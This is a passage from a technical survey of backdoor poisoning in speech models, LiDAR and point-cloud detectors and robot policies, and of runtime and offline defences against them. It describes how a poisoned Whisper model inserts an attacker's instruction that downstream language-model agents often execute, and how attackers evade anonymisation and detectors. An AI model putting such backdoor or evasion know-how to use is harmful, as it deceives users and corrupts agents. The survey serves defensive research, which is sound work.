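The attack made the intended change in 35.0% of the main target's suitable clips and 1.6% of other people's. An unpoisoned Whisper-medium scored 3.4% on the target by the same measure, probably because the reference transcripts came from another Whisper model and contain errors. Without the first training phase, success fell to 12.6% and the rate for other people rose to 4.0%. Ordinary transcription also got worse, with a word error rate on FLEURS of 19.7% instead of 6.7%. A user who compared the altered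 model with the original would notice this damage, even though a changed "not" hardly affects the word error rate.

For the fixed sentence, the first phase made little difference to success, but it reduced false positives and errors in ordinary transcripts. To look for its effect inside the model, Krčo and colleagues took 16 clips on which only the model with both phases produced the attacker's sentence. They copied the output of one late encoder layer from that model into the model without the first phase, which then produced the sentence for 12 of the 16 clips. This is good evidence that the late encoder layers carry the signal, though the sample is small.

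The third version adds an instruction to the end of an otherwise normal transcript. Whisper-medium added it for 93.2% of the main target's clips (the abstract gives 96.9%) and 1.7% of other people's. The researchers passed the altered transcripts to language-model agents in a simulated environment, and the agents often carried out the instruction. It arrived as part of the user's message, so nothing in the text showed that the user hadn't said it. How often the agents acted on it varied with the agent and the speech model, and the published rates count only transcripts in which the instruction appeared. This kind of attack may need to succeed only once, whereas an attacker who rewrites sentences gains a little from each.

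### Defence tests

The researchers fine-tuned backdoored models on clean speech for two of the four additional targets. The table shows how often the fixed sentence still appeared. The target recordings came from the VoxCeleb collection.

| Model and target | Before | After VoxPopuli | After VoxCeleb without the target | After VoxCeleb with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, first target | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
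| Whisper-medium, second target | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, first target | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, second target | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning on clean data practically removed the backdoor from Whisper, even without recordings of the target. A user who adapts the model to a new task might remove the backdoor without knowing about it, so the threat is mainly to people who use an altered Whisper model as they received it. The results for Qwen were less consistent. Fine-tuning on VoxPopuli left much of the backdoor in place, especially for the second target. Fine-tuning on VoxCeleb without the target's recordings nearly removed it for the first target but not for the second. Only clean data that included the target's voice removed it for both, and a user who doesn't know the target could include that voice only by luck. The tests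 did not include the main target, whose backdoor was much stronger and might be harder to remove.

Voice anonymisation alters a recording so that listeners and software can't identify the speaker. One method Krčo and colleagues tested shifts the frequencies that characterise a voice but keeps its rhythm. It reduced the attack success rate to between 3% and 13%. Another transcribes the speech and regenerates it in a different voice, which reduced the rate to below 1%.

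An attacker who expects this defence can evade it. When the second training phase included anonymised recordings of the target, success on anonymised speech rose to between 53% and 99%. Surprisingly, this worked even with the second method, which replaces the voice entirely. Some trace of the speaker may survive in the new recording, or the model may have learned to respond to the sound of the anonymiser. In the second case, it would write the attacker's sentence for anyone who used the anonymiser. A false-positive rate for other people's anonymised speech would distinguish the two explanations, but Krčo and colleagues don't give one.

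## Can a triggered input be caught while the model is running?

Voice anonymisation alters every recording, whereas a runtime detector tests each input before anyone acts on the model's answer and raises an alarm only if the input seems to contain a trigger. The defender does not need to see the training data or change the model. Many detectors only need to query the model with altered copies of the input and check how easily the answer changes.

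### Mixing one input with others

STRIP, the 2019 defence for image classifiers described earlier, mixes a suspicious input with several clean ones and flags it if the average entropy of the predictions falls below a threshold set using clean inputs. A mixture of two clean recordings, say of "left" and "stop", gives the model conflicting evidence. If the model divides its probability equally between the two words, the entropy is 1 bit. If a strong trigger in one recording makes the model give 99% to the target label and 1% to one other word, the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

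This works only if the trigger survives the mixing. Let $z$ be a clean recording and $\alpha$ the share of the suspicious one. If the trigger is an added sound $\delta$, the mixture is

$$\alpha(x+\delta) + (1-\alpha)z = \big[\alpha x + (1-\alpha)z\big] + \alpha\delta$$

which is still speech with the trigger sound on top, only quieter. If the trigger is a transformation $S$ of the whole recording, the mixture is $\alpha S(x) + (1-\alpha)z$, and the second voice has not gone through the transformation. A model with a room-echo backdoor, for example, receives one voice with the echo and one without. If that no longer activates the backdoor, the answer changes as it would for a clean recording, and STRIP misses the trigger.

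Point clouds have the same problem. Ning and colleagues found that STRIP detected clouds with an inserted sphere but not clouds with their shifted-intensity trigger, because the clean points STRIP adds disrupt the shift.

### Answers that are too stable or too fragile

Triggers that do not survive mixing may instead stop working under a mild distortion that leaves the word clear, so the model returns the true label. Wang and colleagues built STEP, released in March 2026, to look for both kinds of abnormal behaviour. The defender sees only the model's label for each query, not its probabilities.

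STEP mixes the clip with other recordings at three mixing ratios, using five random recordings $z_n$ for each ratio $\alpha_k$, and computes how often the label changes:

$$f_B(x)_k = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{n=1}^{5}\mathbf 1\big[f(\alpha_k x + (1-\alpha_k)z_n) \ne f(x)\big]$$

It also applies 11 mild distortions $d_j$, which include noise, echo, low-pass filtering, resampling and changes of speed. For each one it notes whether the label changes:

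$$f_P(x)_j = \mathbf 1\big[f(d_j(x)) \ne f(x)\big]$$

A clean clip's label should change often under mixing but rarely under mild distortion. An added-tone trigger tends to keep the label fixed under mixing, while a room-echo trigger tends to stop working under distortion.

The defender has no triggered examples to learn from. STEP therefore trains a one-class support vector machine on each set of features. This type of classifier learns the range of clean inputs and gives a higher anomaly score to anything outside it. After rescaling both scores to between 0 and 1, STEP combines them as

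$$s = (1-\beta)\,\hat s_P + \beta\,\hat s_B, \qquad \beta = \frac{1/\sigma_B^2}{1/\sigma_P^2 + 1/\sigma_B^2}$$

where $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores on clean clips. The score that varies less on clean clips gets more weight.

The published description seems to leave out a step. Wang and colleagues used a linear one-class machine, which scores larger values as more normal when no feature is negative. As described, the machine would rate a clip whose label changes under every distortion as especially normal. Counting unchanged labels instead of changed ones would fix this, and their code may do so.

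### Results on seven attacks

The main test used a network that identifies 251 speakers, with 20% of the training clips poisoned. The table gives two measures for each attack. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random triggered clip gets a higher anomaly score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The equal error rate (EER) is the detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of triggered clips it misses equals the share of clean clips it flags.

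| Trigger | STRIP: AUROC / EER | STEP: AUROC / EER |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 99.97% / 0.8% | 99.97% / 0.5% |
| Environmental sound | 100% / 0.1% | 99.9% / 0.3% |
| "Ultrasonic" tone | 99.97% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.1% |
| Raised pitch and masked signal (PBSM) | 91.6% / 14.5% | 97.3% / 8.5% |
| Guitar effects (JingleBack) | 88.4% / 19.0% | 95.0% / 8.1% |
| Emotional tone of voice (EmoBack) | 76.6% / 29.7% | 97.7% / 6.8% |
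| Room echo (TrojanRoom) | 76.2% / 30.2% | 95.7% / 7.5% |
| Average | 90.39% / 13.54% | 97.92% / 4.54% |

STEP benefits from using both kinds of test because each detects some triggers better than the other. With mixing alone, its AUROC was 99.8% for the fixed tone, but only 57% for the emotional voice and 58% for the room echo, barely better than guessing. With distortion alone, it was 90% for the fixed tone and 94% for each of the other two.

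The averages depend on the choice of attacks. Three of the seven add a sound, and STRIP already detected those almost perfectly. Over the other four, STEP's mean EER is 7.7% and STRIP's is 23.3%, so both STEP's advantage and its error are larger than over all seven. The "ultrasonic" tone cannot have been ultrasonic, because recordings sampled at 16 kHz cannot contain frequencies that high, so that row is in effect a second test of an ordinary tone.

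A poisoning rate of 20% is also far higher than most of these attacks need, and several work with 1% of clips or less. Heavier poisoning probably strengthens the model's response to the trigger, which would make added sounds easier to detect. Wang and colleagues report no results for lower rates.

STEP worked about as well with a different speaker network (98.3% AUROC) and with the original network retrained on speech commands (97.5%). With two simpler command networks, the EER rose to 10.6% and 11.7%. In speaker verification, STEP detected the tones of the cluster attack with an EER of 1.2%. Wang and colleagues did not test transcription, where a detector would need to measure how much the text changes, not just whether it changes.

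In a small over-the-air test, Wang and colleagues played 60 triggered clips in a meeting room and recorded each on three phones. The attack succeeded on nearly all of the 180 recordings, and STEP flagged every recording on which it succeeded. But they report no clean clips recorded the same way. Playing speech through a loudspeaker changes it, so a detector calibrated on the original files might flag clean recordings from that room too.

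They also argue, without testing it, that an attacker would struggle to evade both tests, because a trigger that survives distortion tends to dominate mixtures. An obvious candidate for evading both is a trigger about as robust as speech itself, such as another person's voice. Neither the voice-conversion attack nor the backdoor that responds to one person's natural voice was among the seven.

### Image methods that fail on sound

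SCALE-UP, another detector designed for images, multiplies the input by a constant and flags it if the label stays unusually stable. On STEP's seven attacks it had an AUROC of 50%. The speaker network normalises each clip separately before processing it. In a common form of this step, it subtracts the clip's mean $\mu_x$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_x$. For any $a > 0$,

$$\frac{ax - \mu_{ax}}{\sigma_{ax}} = \frac{ax - a\mu_x}{a\sigma_x} = \frac{x - \mu_x}{\sigma_x}$$

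so an amplified clip reaches the network as exactly the same numbers. No label ever changes, and clean and triggered clips get the same score. Image models usually normalise with constants computed over the whole dataset, so a brightened image stays brighter. The speaker-verification code in the cluster attack does not normalise clips separately, and there SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 98%. A defender should therefore check the preprocessing before relying on this method.

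A third method, TeCo, compares an input's predictions under many corruptions. Its average AUROC was 23%, far below the 50% expected by chance, so its scores did help separate triggered from clean inputs but tended to rank them in the wrong order. Reversing the scores would give 77% on average and 95% for the room echo. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the corruptions damaging clean speech more than the triggers. But they also describe TeCo as flagging inputs with unusually stable predictions, in which case triggers that withstood corruption better than clean speech would produce a high AUROC. The low AUROC makes more sense if most of the triggers were more fragile than clean speech, which is the assumption behind STEP.

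### False alarms when attacks are rare

An EER of 4.54% sounds low, but nearly all inputs to a real system are clean. Suppose one input in 10,000 contains a trigger. Among the 9,999 clean inputs, STEP would raise about 454 false alarms, and it would catch the triggered one with a probability of about 95%. If $\pi$ is the share of triggered inputs, $t$ the detection rate and $r$ the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

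$$P(\text{trigger}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)r} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.9546}{0.0001 \times 0.9546 + 0.9999 \times 0.0454} \approx 0.2\%$$

The defender can choose a stricter threshold. For false alarms to be no more common than triggers, STEP could flag only about one clean clip in 10,000. AUROC and EER don't measure how many triggers it would still catch at that threshold. To establish with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000, about 30,000 clean clips would have to pass without an alarm.

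The harm from false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. A voice assistant can ask the user to repeat a command, although a user whose voice the detector flags as unusual might have to repeat every command. A vehicle can't ask for another scene, and at ten LiDAR scans per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce an alarm every ten seconds on average.

### Cleaning a suspicious recording

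False alarms cost less if the system can remove the suspected trigger and carry on. SpeechGuard, which Xin and Lv first published in 2024, combines detection with this kind of cleaning. Its detector is a version of STRIP that adjusts the loudness of the added recording. If $x$ is the input, $p$ the added recording and $q$ the desired signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, the mixture is $x + \alpha p$ with

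$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t x^2(t)}{10^{q/10}\sum_t p^2(t)}}$$

With $q$ set to 10, the added recording always has a tenth of the input's energy. Without this scaling, the same recording might drown out a quiet command and hardly affect a loud one.

They tested three triggers (random noise, an environmental sound and a 6 kHz tone) on spoken commands and spoken digits, with 1% of clips poisoned. When the detector flagged 1% of clean clips, it missed at most 1.5% of triggered clips on a convolutional network, but 3% to 16% on a recurrent one. They give no results for the original STRIP, so the benefit of adjusting the loudness is unclear. They describe the 6 kHz tone as inaudible, although people hear well at that frequency.

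To clean a flagged clip, SpeechGuard converts it to a spectrogram and multiplies each cell by a mask value between 0 and 1. The ideal mask is 1 where speech has more energy than the trigger and 0 elsewhere. A neural network learns to predict this mask from the spectrogram. SpeechGuard then converts the masked spectrogram back to a waveform for the speech model.

Cleaning reduced the attack's success rate from at least 98% to between 0.4% and 9.4%. The model identified the right word in 86–95% of cleaned clips when the trigger was the environmental sound or the tone, and in 61–87% when it was random noise, which covers the same frequencies as speech. Xin and Lv also put clips without a trigger through the same process. The model's accuracy on these clips fell by 0.6 to 11 percentage points with masks trained on the two narrower-band sounds, and by 14 to 36 points with masks trained on random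 noise. If the detector wrongly flags only 1% of clips without a trigger, even the largest of these losses lowers overall accuracy by less than half a point.

The mask's training data is harder to justify. Xin and Lv train on 100 triggered clips that the detector has already caught, together with "corresponding clean samples". A defender of a live system has the triggered recording but not the same recording without the trigger, and Xin and Lv do not explain where the clean copy would come from. The method also assumes that speech and trigger occupy different cells of the spectrogram. A trigger that raises the pitch or changes the voice alters the speech itself, so no mask could separate the two.

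### Point-cloud classifiers

*PointCRT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies several types of corruption to a point cloud and makes each one more severe until the classifier's label changes. The lowest severity that changes the label under each corruption becomes one entry in a vector:

$$v_c(x) = \min\{k : f(T_{c,k}(x)) \ne f(x)\}$$

Here $T_{c,k}$ is corruption $c$ at severity $k$. A second, nonlinear classifier separates the vectors of triggered clouds from those of clean ones. The average AUROC was above 93%, and the average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggers detected, was above 0.86. PointCRT makes no assumption about the type of trigger, but it needs clean samples for reference.

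*CloudFort* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2024; a different group from the one behind FlowMur) proposed a defence that needs no clean data and tries to recover the true label. It cuts the space around an object into eight parts and makes eight copies of the point cloud, each missing one part. If the trigger is a small cluster inside one part, seven copies still contain it and get the attacker's label, while the eighth should get the true one. The defence repeats this with the cuts rotated by 45° about each of the three axes in turn, giving 32 predictions in total. Ideally, 28 are the attacker's label and four are the true label.

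Removing an eighth of an object can change its predicted label even when no trigger is present. CloudFort therefore assumes there is a trigger only if at least three of the four sets of cuts give conflicting labels and the total number of different labels is small. If both conditions hold, it picks the label whose count is closest to four. Otherwise it keeps the original prediction.

Lan and colleagues tested CloudFort against the cluster attack of Xiang and colleagues, using eight pairs of true and target classes and three networks. The attack's success rate was at most 14% for seven pairs, but 63% to 94% for the eighth, cars labelled as plants. They suggest that the networks' features for these two classes overlap. When they kept cars as the true class but changed the target, the attack succeeded only 6% of the time for flower pots and 18% for bathtubs on the one network they tried.

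CloudFort's accuracy on clean objects was 79% to 85%, while Ning and colleagues report 90% to 92% for unpoisoned versions of the same three networks on the same dataset. The training setups differ, but a loss of around ten points is hard to reconcile with the claim that CloudFort doesn't compromise accuracy. With a single set of cuts, CloudFort stopped the attack about as well but was less accurate on clean objects (72% to 82%). It also depends on the trigger being compact. Rotation, local bending and shifted intensity affect points all over the object, so deleting one part leaves the rest of the trigger in place.

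Outlier removal takes much less computation, since it filters the points once and requires no extra predictions, but some compact triggers survive it. On PointNet++, the randomly filled spheres of Xiang and colleagues still succeeded on 85% to 100% of triggered clouds after filtering. CloudFort reduced the success rate of the same type of trigger on that network to 5% or less for seven of its eight class pairs, though the pairs in the two studies may differ. Ning and colleagues added random noise to the intensity values at test time, but this stopped their intensity trigger only when the noise happened to roughly cancel the trigger's shift.

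### From a single object to a street scene

PointCRT and CloudFort track one label across many altered copies of an object. In a LiDAR scan, a defender would have to track every box. The defender could count a box as changed if the altered scan has no overlapping box of the same class. This could reveal false objects and wrong classes. A hidden car has no box to track, so the defender would have to look for boxes that appear only after the alteration. CloudFort's principle suits this case because deleting a roof trigger's points should make the car reappear.

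It is hard to know where to delete points. An area of 70 by 80 metres, divided into square cells 2 metres wide, has 1,400 cells. Testing them one at a time would take 1,400 runs of the detector for each scan, and a new scan arrives every tenth of a second. Deleting points from many distant cells at once would reduce the number of runs, and so would testing only clusters of points that could be vehicles.

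A version of PointCRT for scenes could use the corruptions in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (2023), which defines 27 types for LiDAR and camera data. But much milder corruption makes a detector miss a distant pedestrian than a nearby car. So the clean reference data would need examples of each class at each distance, or the defense would treat every distant pedestrian as suspicious.

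Filtering the scan could do direct harm. Parsons and Li point out that aggressive outlier removal or downsampling removes some of the few returns from pedestrians and cyclists, which are the objects their Mirage attack targets. They add that these filters were meant for clouds of a few thousand points, not for scenes with about 100,000.

The filter in Ning and colleagues' tests compares each point's average distance to its 30 nearest neighbours with the average for the whole cloud. A pedestrian who returns 100 points at 20 metres returns only about 25 at 40 metres, so each point's 30 nearest neighbours must include some from the road or a wall. This raises the average distance and makes the pedestrian look like noise. Mirage's trigger has 1,000 points within a metre of its centre, so the filter would probably keep the trigger and delete part of the pedestrian.

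Chan and colleagues proposed Detector Cleanse, a runtime defence for ordinary images, alongside their BadDet attacks. It applies STRIP's idea to each predicted box separately, blending pieces of clean images into the box and computing the average entropy of the class prediction there. It flags a box if this entropy is unusually low or high, since the BadDet attacks shift entropy in both directions. It cannot test a box that the trigger has removed completely.

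There is little evidence from backdoored LiDAR detectors. Parsons and Li discuss several runtime defences but test none. They cite a survey in which rotating the scene was, on average, the best simple protection for 3D detectors against adversarial perturbations, but it helped little once the attacker knew about it. The noise and JPEG compression tests on BadFusion altered only the camera image, so they don't show whether cleaning a point cloud would help.

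### Removing a trigger from a robot's view

The closest tested case for trigger objects in front of a robot's camera involves policies, models that turn camera images directly into movements. Li, Fu and colleagues developed Bera, a defence that looks for small areas of the image whose internal features lie far from those of clean images and that receive an unusual amount of attention from the policy's later layers. Attention is the weight a network assigns to each part of its input. Bera masks these areas and uses another network to fill them in, and the policy then acts on the repaired image.

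Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, tested Bera on two policies and four tasks, such as grasping a can and lifting a cube, with 30 trials per task. A checkerboard trigger covering 10% of the view made the robot perform the attacker's movement in 90% to 97% of trials. With Bera, this fell to 3% to 13%. Without the trigger, Bera reduced the number of successful trials by at most one in 30. The robot didn't always complete the intended action when the trigger was present, even with Bera. On one of the policies, it did so in 67% to 83% of triggered trials. The poisoning rate was 30%. The defender needs access to the policy's internal features and attention.

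Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler defence on an industrial arm that sorts objects by colour. Their system marks the objects that matter for the task, then erases any other areas of the image that attract the policy's attention. In five runs with the trigger present, they report one attack and five successful sorts, which is consistent only if the robot completed the task despite the attack. After fine-tuning on clean data instead, the attack worked in three or four of five runs and the robot never completed the task. The image cleaning slowed the robot only slightly, from 32 to 29 cycles in ten minutes on a small onboard computer.

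Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that erasing the background can't remove a trigger on the object the robot is handling. The triggers in 6DAttack are separate objects, so erasing the background might also work for pose estimation. If the estimator uses depth, the defence would have to remove the trigger from the depth map as well as the image. Any repair that changed the target's outline could itself shift the estimated pose.

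## Can poisoned data be found, or a backdoor removed from a trained model?

Runtime detectors leave the backdoor in the model, so they must check every input while the model is in use. A developer who has the training data or the weights can try to remove the poisoned data or the backdoor before deployment, which Xin and Lv call offline defence. The developer can screen the data, train in a way that keeps the model from learning the poison, search the trained model for a trigger, or repair its weights. The best-known methods come from research on image classifiers, and there are few tests of them on models that output boxes, poses or transcripts.

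### Screening the data by its features

Activation clustering and Spectral Signatures both begin by training a model on the suspect data. The defender then takes all training examples with one label and records their feature vectors. Clean clips labelled "stop" have that label because of the word, and poisoned ones because of the trigger, so their features should differ. Activation clustering reduces the vectors to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups, one of which should contain the poison. Spectral Signatures finds the direction $v$ along which the vectors vary most, gives example $i$ the score

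$$s_i = \big(v\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2$$

where $\bar h$ is the average vector, and discards the examples with the highest scores.

Both methods work best when the trigger is a major source of variation within the group. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the group is poisoned and the trigger shifts the average feature vector by $\Delta$. This adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ in the direction of the shift. To match the largest ordinary variation, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the shift must be about

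$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}$$

That is 4.6 standard deviations if 5% of the group is poisoned, but 32 if only 0.1% is.

Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, tested activation clustering on a speech language model with the typewriter-click backdoor described earlier. They attacked transcription, emotion, gender and age in separate runs, poisoning 5% of clips for transcription and 7.5% for the others. In all four runs, splitting the clips into two clusters failed to isolate the poisoned ones. The encoder had learned several tasks at once, and except in the attack on gender, the clusters mainly separated men from women. In the age attack, one cluster was 98% male and only 35% poisoned.

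With four clusters, the poisoned clips ended up together in every run. But the researchers found that number by trial and error, which a defender can't do without knowing which clips are poisoned. Clusters can also form around features unrelated to the backdoor. In the emotion attack, 84% of the clips in one cluster were of actors saying "It's eleven o'clock".

Transcription and age estimation have no fixed classes, so Fortier and colleagues had to create groups to search. For transcription, they mixed 500 poisoned clips with 10,000 clean ones. For age estimation, they took everyone aged 18 to 32, a range centred on the attacker's target of 25, which a real defender would not know. For pose estimation, a defender could group scenes by object, but camera angle and lighting might change the features more than a trigger does. This approach appears to be untested.

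Simpler checks on the annotations might catch some of these attacks. In the transcription attack, about one training clip in 20 had the same false transcript, so sorting the transcripts would reveal the repetition. For poses, a reviewer can draw the object's 3D model over the image in its labelled position. A 10 cm offset, as in the earlier example, would be obvious.

### Would screening find Mirage?

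Mirage leaves every annotation correct, so these checks would find nothing. Parsons and Li argue that feature-based screening would fail too, because the label matches the object, the trigger is a small part of a scene full of normal objects, and a detector's variable-length list of boxes gives no obvious feature vector to cluster. They did not run any of the defences.

These reasons are weaker than they look. Feature-based screening needs only a difference between examples with the same label, so the labels don't have to be wrong. The curator could also reduce the dilution by using the annotated boxes to extract one feature vector per car and comparing the cars with each other.

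The small amount of poison the attack needs is a better reason to expect failure. If the 3,260 training frames contain four cars each on average, the 16 cars with the trigger are 0.12% of all cars. By the formula above, the trigger would have to shift the features by about 29 standard deviations. Splitting the cars into two clusters would more likely separate near cars from distant ones than cars with the trigger from those without it.

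The trigger that Parsons and Li tested contains four nearly identical copies of every point, so another easy way to find it is to search for near-duplicate points, which should expose all 16 frames. This search would not help if the trigger were a real object recorded by a real scanner.

For a physical version, Parsons and Li propose a highly reflective object whose points get the sensor's maximum intensity reading. A curator could flag frames with compact groups of such points, but Parsons and Li argue that a simple threshold would raise too many false alarms because ordinary road signs throughout KITTI also produce maximum readings. If a third of the clean frames contained a sign, for example, the filter would flag about 1,080 clean frames along with the 16 poisoned ones.

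However, road signs stand beside the road, so a filter restricted to points inside car boxes would ignore most of them, though it would have to allow for reflective number plates. Nobody seems to have measured the false-alarm rate of either filter. The experiments can't settle the question, because the simulated points had random intensities between half and full scale, and most were not saturated.

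Defenders can also remove outliers before training, but a filter of this kind, applied at test time, left the density-matched clusters of Xiang and colleagues largely intact. That test used classifiers of single objects, not detectors.

### Training so that the model does not learn the poison

Anti-backdoor learning relies on speed. A trigger that always goes with the same label is an easy rule to learn, so the loss on poisoned examples should fall faster than on clean ones. The defender trains for a short time, sets aside the examples with the lowest loss as suspects, and later solves

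$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{suspects}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the suspect samples' labels, which should break the link between trigger and label. The defender doesn't need a separate clean dataset.

There appear to be no published tests of this method on LiDAR detectors or pose estimators, and there are reasons to doubt that it would work on them. Mirage attacks a detector that already recognises cars, so the loss is low for most clean cars as well as for those with the trigger.

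If the attacker deletes a car's box, that car has a low loss from the start, because a detector trained from scratch initially finds no cars. The loss should rise as the detector learns what a car looks like, then fall again once it learns that cars with the trigger have no box. The defender would have to measure the loss at the right moment and locate the car without an annotation. The method may work better for transcription if the attacker uses one fixed sentence, because a decoder quickly learns to complete a sentence it has seen many times.

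The closest test on a LiDAR detector is the roof-object defence of Zhang and colleagues, which left the attack working most of the time.

### Searching the model for a trigger

Neural Cleanse assumes that a backdoor gives the attacker a shortcut to one label. For each label $y$, the defender searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that turn clean inputs into that label while changing as little as possible:

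$$\min_{m,p}\; \sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\,y\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask determines which parts of the input the pattern replaces, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large mask. If one label needs a much smaller mask than the others, the defender suspects a backdoor and has an approximate copy of its trigger.

A speech-command model with ten words needs only ten searches, one per word. A small mask could cover an added tone, which occupies a few cells of the spectrogram, but not a change of pitch or voice, which affects the whole recording.

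Models with continuous outputs need a different search. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, the work on gaze and head pose mentioned earlier, trains a network $G$ to alter the inputs so that the outputs vary as little as possible:

$$\min_G\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}_i\big[f(G(x_i))_j\big]$$

where $d$ is the number of output values. If a backdoor sends every triggered image to one fixed output, the search can bring this variation close to zero.

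A version for 6DAttack would minimise the variation in the offset from the true pose, but this has a useless solution, a $G$ that changes nothing and so always gives an offset of zero. The defender would also have to require a minimum offset, which nobody appears to have tried.

Parsons and Li dismiss the approach for LiDAR detectors because it assumes a bounded input and one trigger per class. It may also produce false alarms. Mirage begins by searching for a cluster of points that makes an unpoisoned detector report a car. If such clusters are easy to find for any detector, finding one is not evidence of a backdoor.

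An inspection can also miss a backdoor that has not yet been activated. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a backdoor in image classifiers that is activated by machine unlearning, a procedure that removes the influence of chosen training examples. The attack rarely succeeds before that step.

### Removing idle units

Fine-pruning assumes that the units that respond to the trigger are inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean examples through the model, deletes the least active units and fine-tunes the rest on clean data.

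In *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025) tested this on speech-command classifiers with 10% of training clips poisoned. The defender had 5% of the clean training data, or about 700 one-second clips if the dataset was the same size as the one Koffas and colleagues used in their ultrasonic experiments. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate (the share of triggered clips classified as the target word), then the accuracy on clean clips, both averaged over ten words.

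| Model (number of attacks) | No defence | Fine-pruning | Zhou and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (5) | 91.7% / 94.5% | 25.0% / 31.6% | 9.7% / 90.4% |
| LSTM (5) | 94.9% / 94.8% | 79.6% / 70.9% | 10.9% / 87.1% |
| Small CNN (3) | 99.6% / 90.6% | 65.0% / 63.2% | 32.2% / 80.6% |
| KWT (2) | 96.0% / 91.3% | 20.2% / 71.5% | 16.6% / 84.3% |
| EAT (2) | 99.5% / 95.5% | 0.0% / 10.0% | 2.9% / 95.1% |

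Fine-pruning damaged every model. An accuracy of 10% on ten words is no better than guessing, so the 0% success rate on EAT only means that the ruined model never gave the target word. In FlowMur's attack on ResNet, fine-pruning raised the success rate from 62.6% to 86.2%, while accuracy fell to 29.6%. The damaged model may have been giving the target word for many clips, whether or not they contained the trigger.

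Zhou and colleagues looked for the units the backdoor uses by setting one unit at a time to zero and measuring how much the loss rose, both on clean clips and on triggered clips with the target label. Some units mattered for both, so deleting them to weaken the backdoor also harms normal recognition. A defender can't repeat this measurement without the trigger.

Their own method leaves the units in place. They noticed that units involved in the backdoor tend to have larger gradients on clean clips, so they fine-tune with a penalty on the size of the gradient:

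$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ce}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{ce}}(\theta)\rVert_2$$

Here $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss. Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives of the loss. Zhou and colleagues approximate it by averaging the gradient $g(\theta)$ with a second one, taken a short step $r$ uphill:

$$(1-\alpha)\,g(\theta) + \alpha\, g\!\left(\theta + r\,\frac{g(\theta)}{\lVert g(\theta)\rVert_2}\right)$$

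with $r = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.7$.

This worked much better than fine-pruning, but not on every attack. The guitar-effect trigger still succeeded 48% of the time on the small convolutional network, and FlowMur succeeded 33% of the time on the LSTM. The main comparison leaves out ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean clips, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributes.

In other classifier tests, pruning that weakened the backdoor also lowered accuracy. For *DRL-CLBA* (2026), a clean-label attack on speech classifiers, heavy pruning reduced the attack's success and the model's accuracy almost equally. The attack also still worked after fine-tuning, and clean accuracy stayed above 92% throughout. On image classifiers, *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* reports that pruning removed the activated backdoor only with a large loss of accuracy.

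No one appears to have tested fine-pruning on LiDAR detectors. It could be risky, because units that are idle in most street scenes may respond to rare objects, such as a cyclist at an unusual angle. The closest evidence on repair is for BadFusion, an attack that regularization and fine-tuning barely weakened.

### Why clean fine-tuning has such different results

Fine-tuning on clean speech practically removed the backdoor that *You Are the Trigger* planted in Whisper-medium, but retraining on clean scenes did not lower 6DAttack's success rate.

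Part of the contrast comes from how success is scored. The Whisper attack counts as successful only if the exact sentence appears, so a backdoor that still garbled the transcript would count as removed. The pose attack counts as successful if the predicted pose is wrong enough, even if it isn't the pose the attacker chose. Under the stricter Whisper criterion, the drift away from the attacker's pose during retraining would count as at least partial removal. The word error rate on the targets' speech after fine-tuning would show whether Whisper had recovered.

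The clean data may also affect the two triggers differently. A voice shares most of its features with other voices, so training on other people's speech can change how the model responds to the target voice, but clean pose scenes may contain nothing like the trigger object.

The model's earlier training may also matter. Whisper could already transcribe accurately before the attacker altered it, so it may easily return to ordinary transcription. The poisoned pose estimator had probably never learned the right answer with the trigger in view. But earlier training can't be the whole explanation, because Yun and colleagues also altered an already trained encoder, using a single pass over about 115 hours of audio, and their backdoor survived normal fine-tuning. They changed the output of an early layer, which all later layers depend on, whereas the Whisper backdoor seems to rely on late encoder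 layers.

More clean data or longer training might have weakened the backdoor in the pose estimator. Guo and colleagues varied the amount of clean data without reducing the attack's success, but they don't report how long they retrained. Training for 80,000 updates instead of 25,000 largely removed Yun and colleagues' backdoor, but the longer run also used more speech, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the extra data and how much from the longer training.

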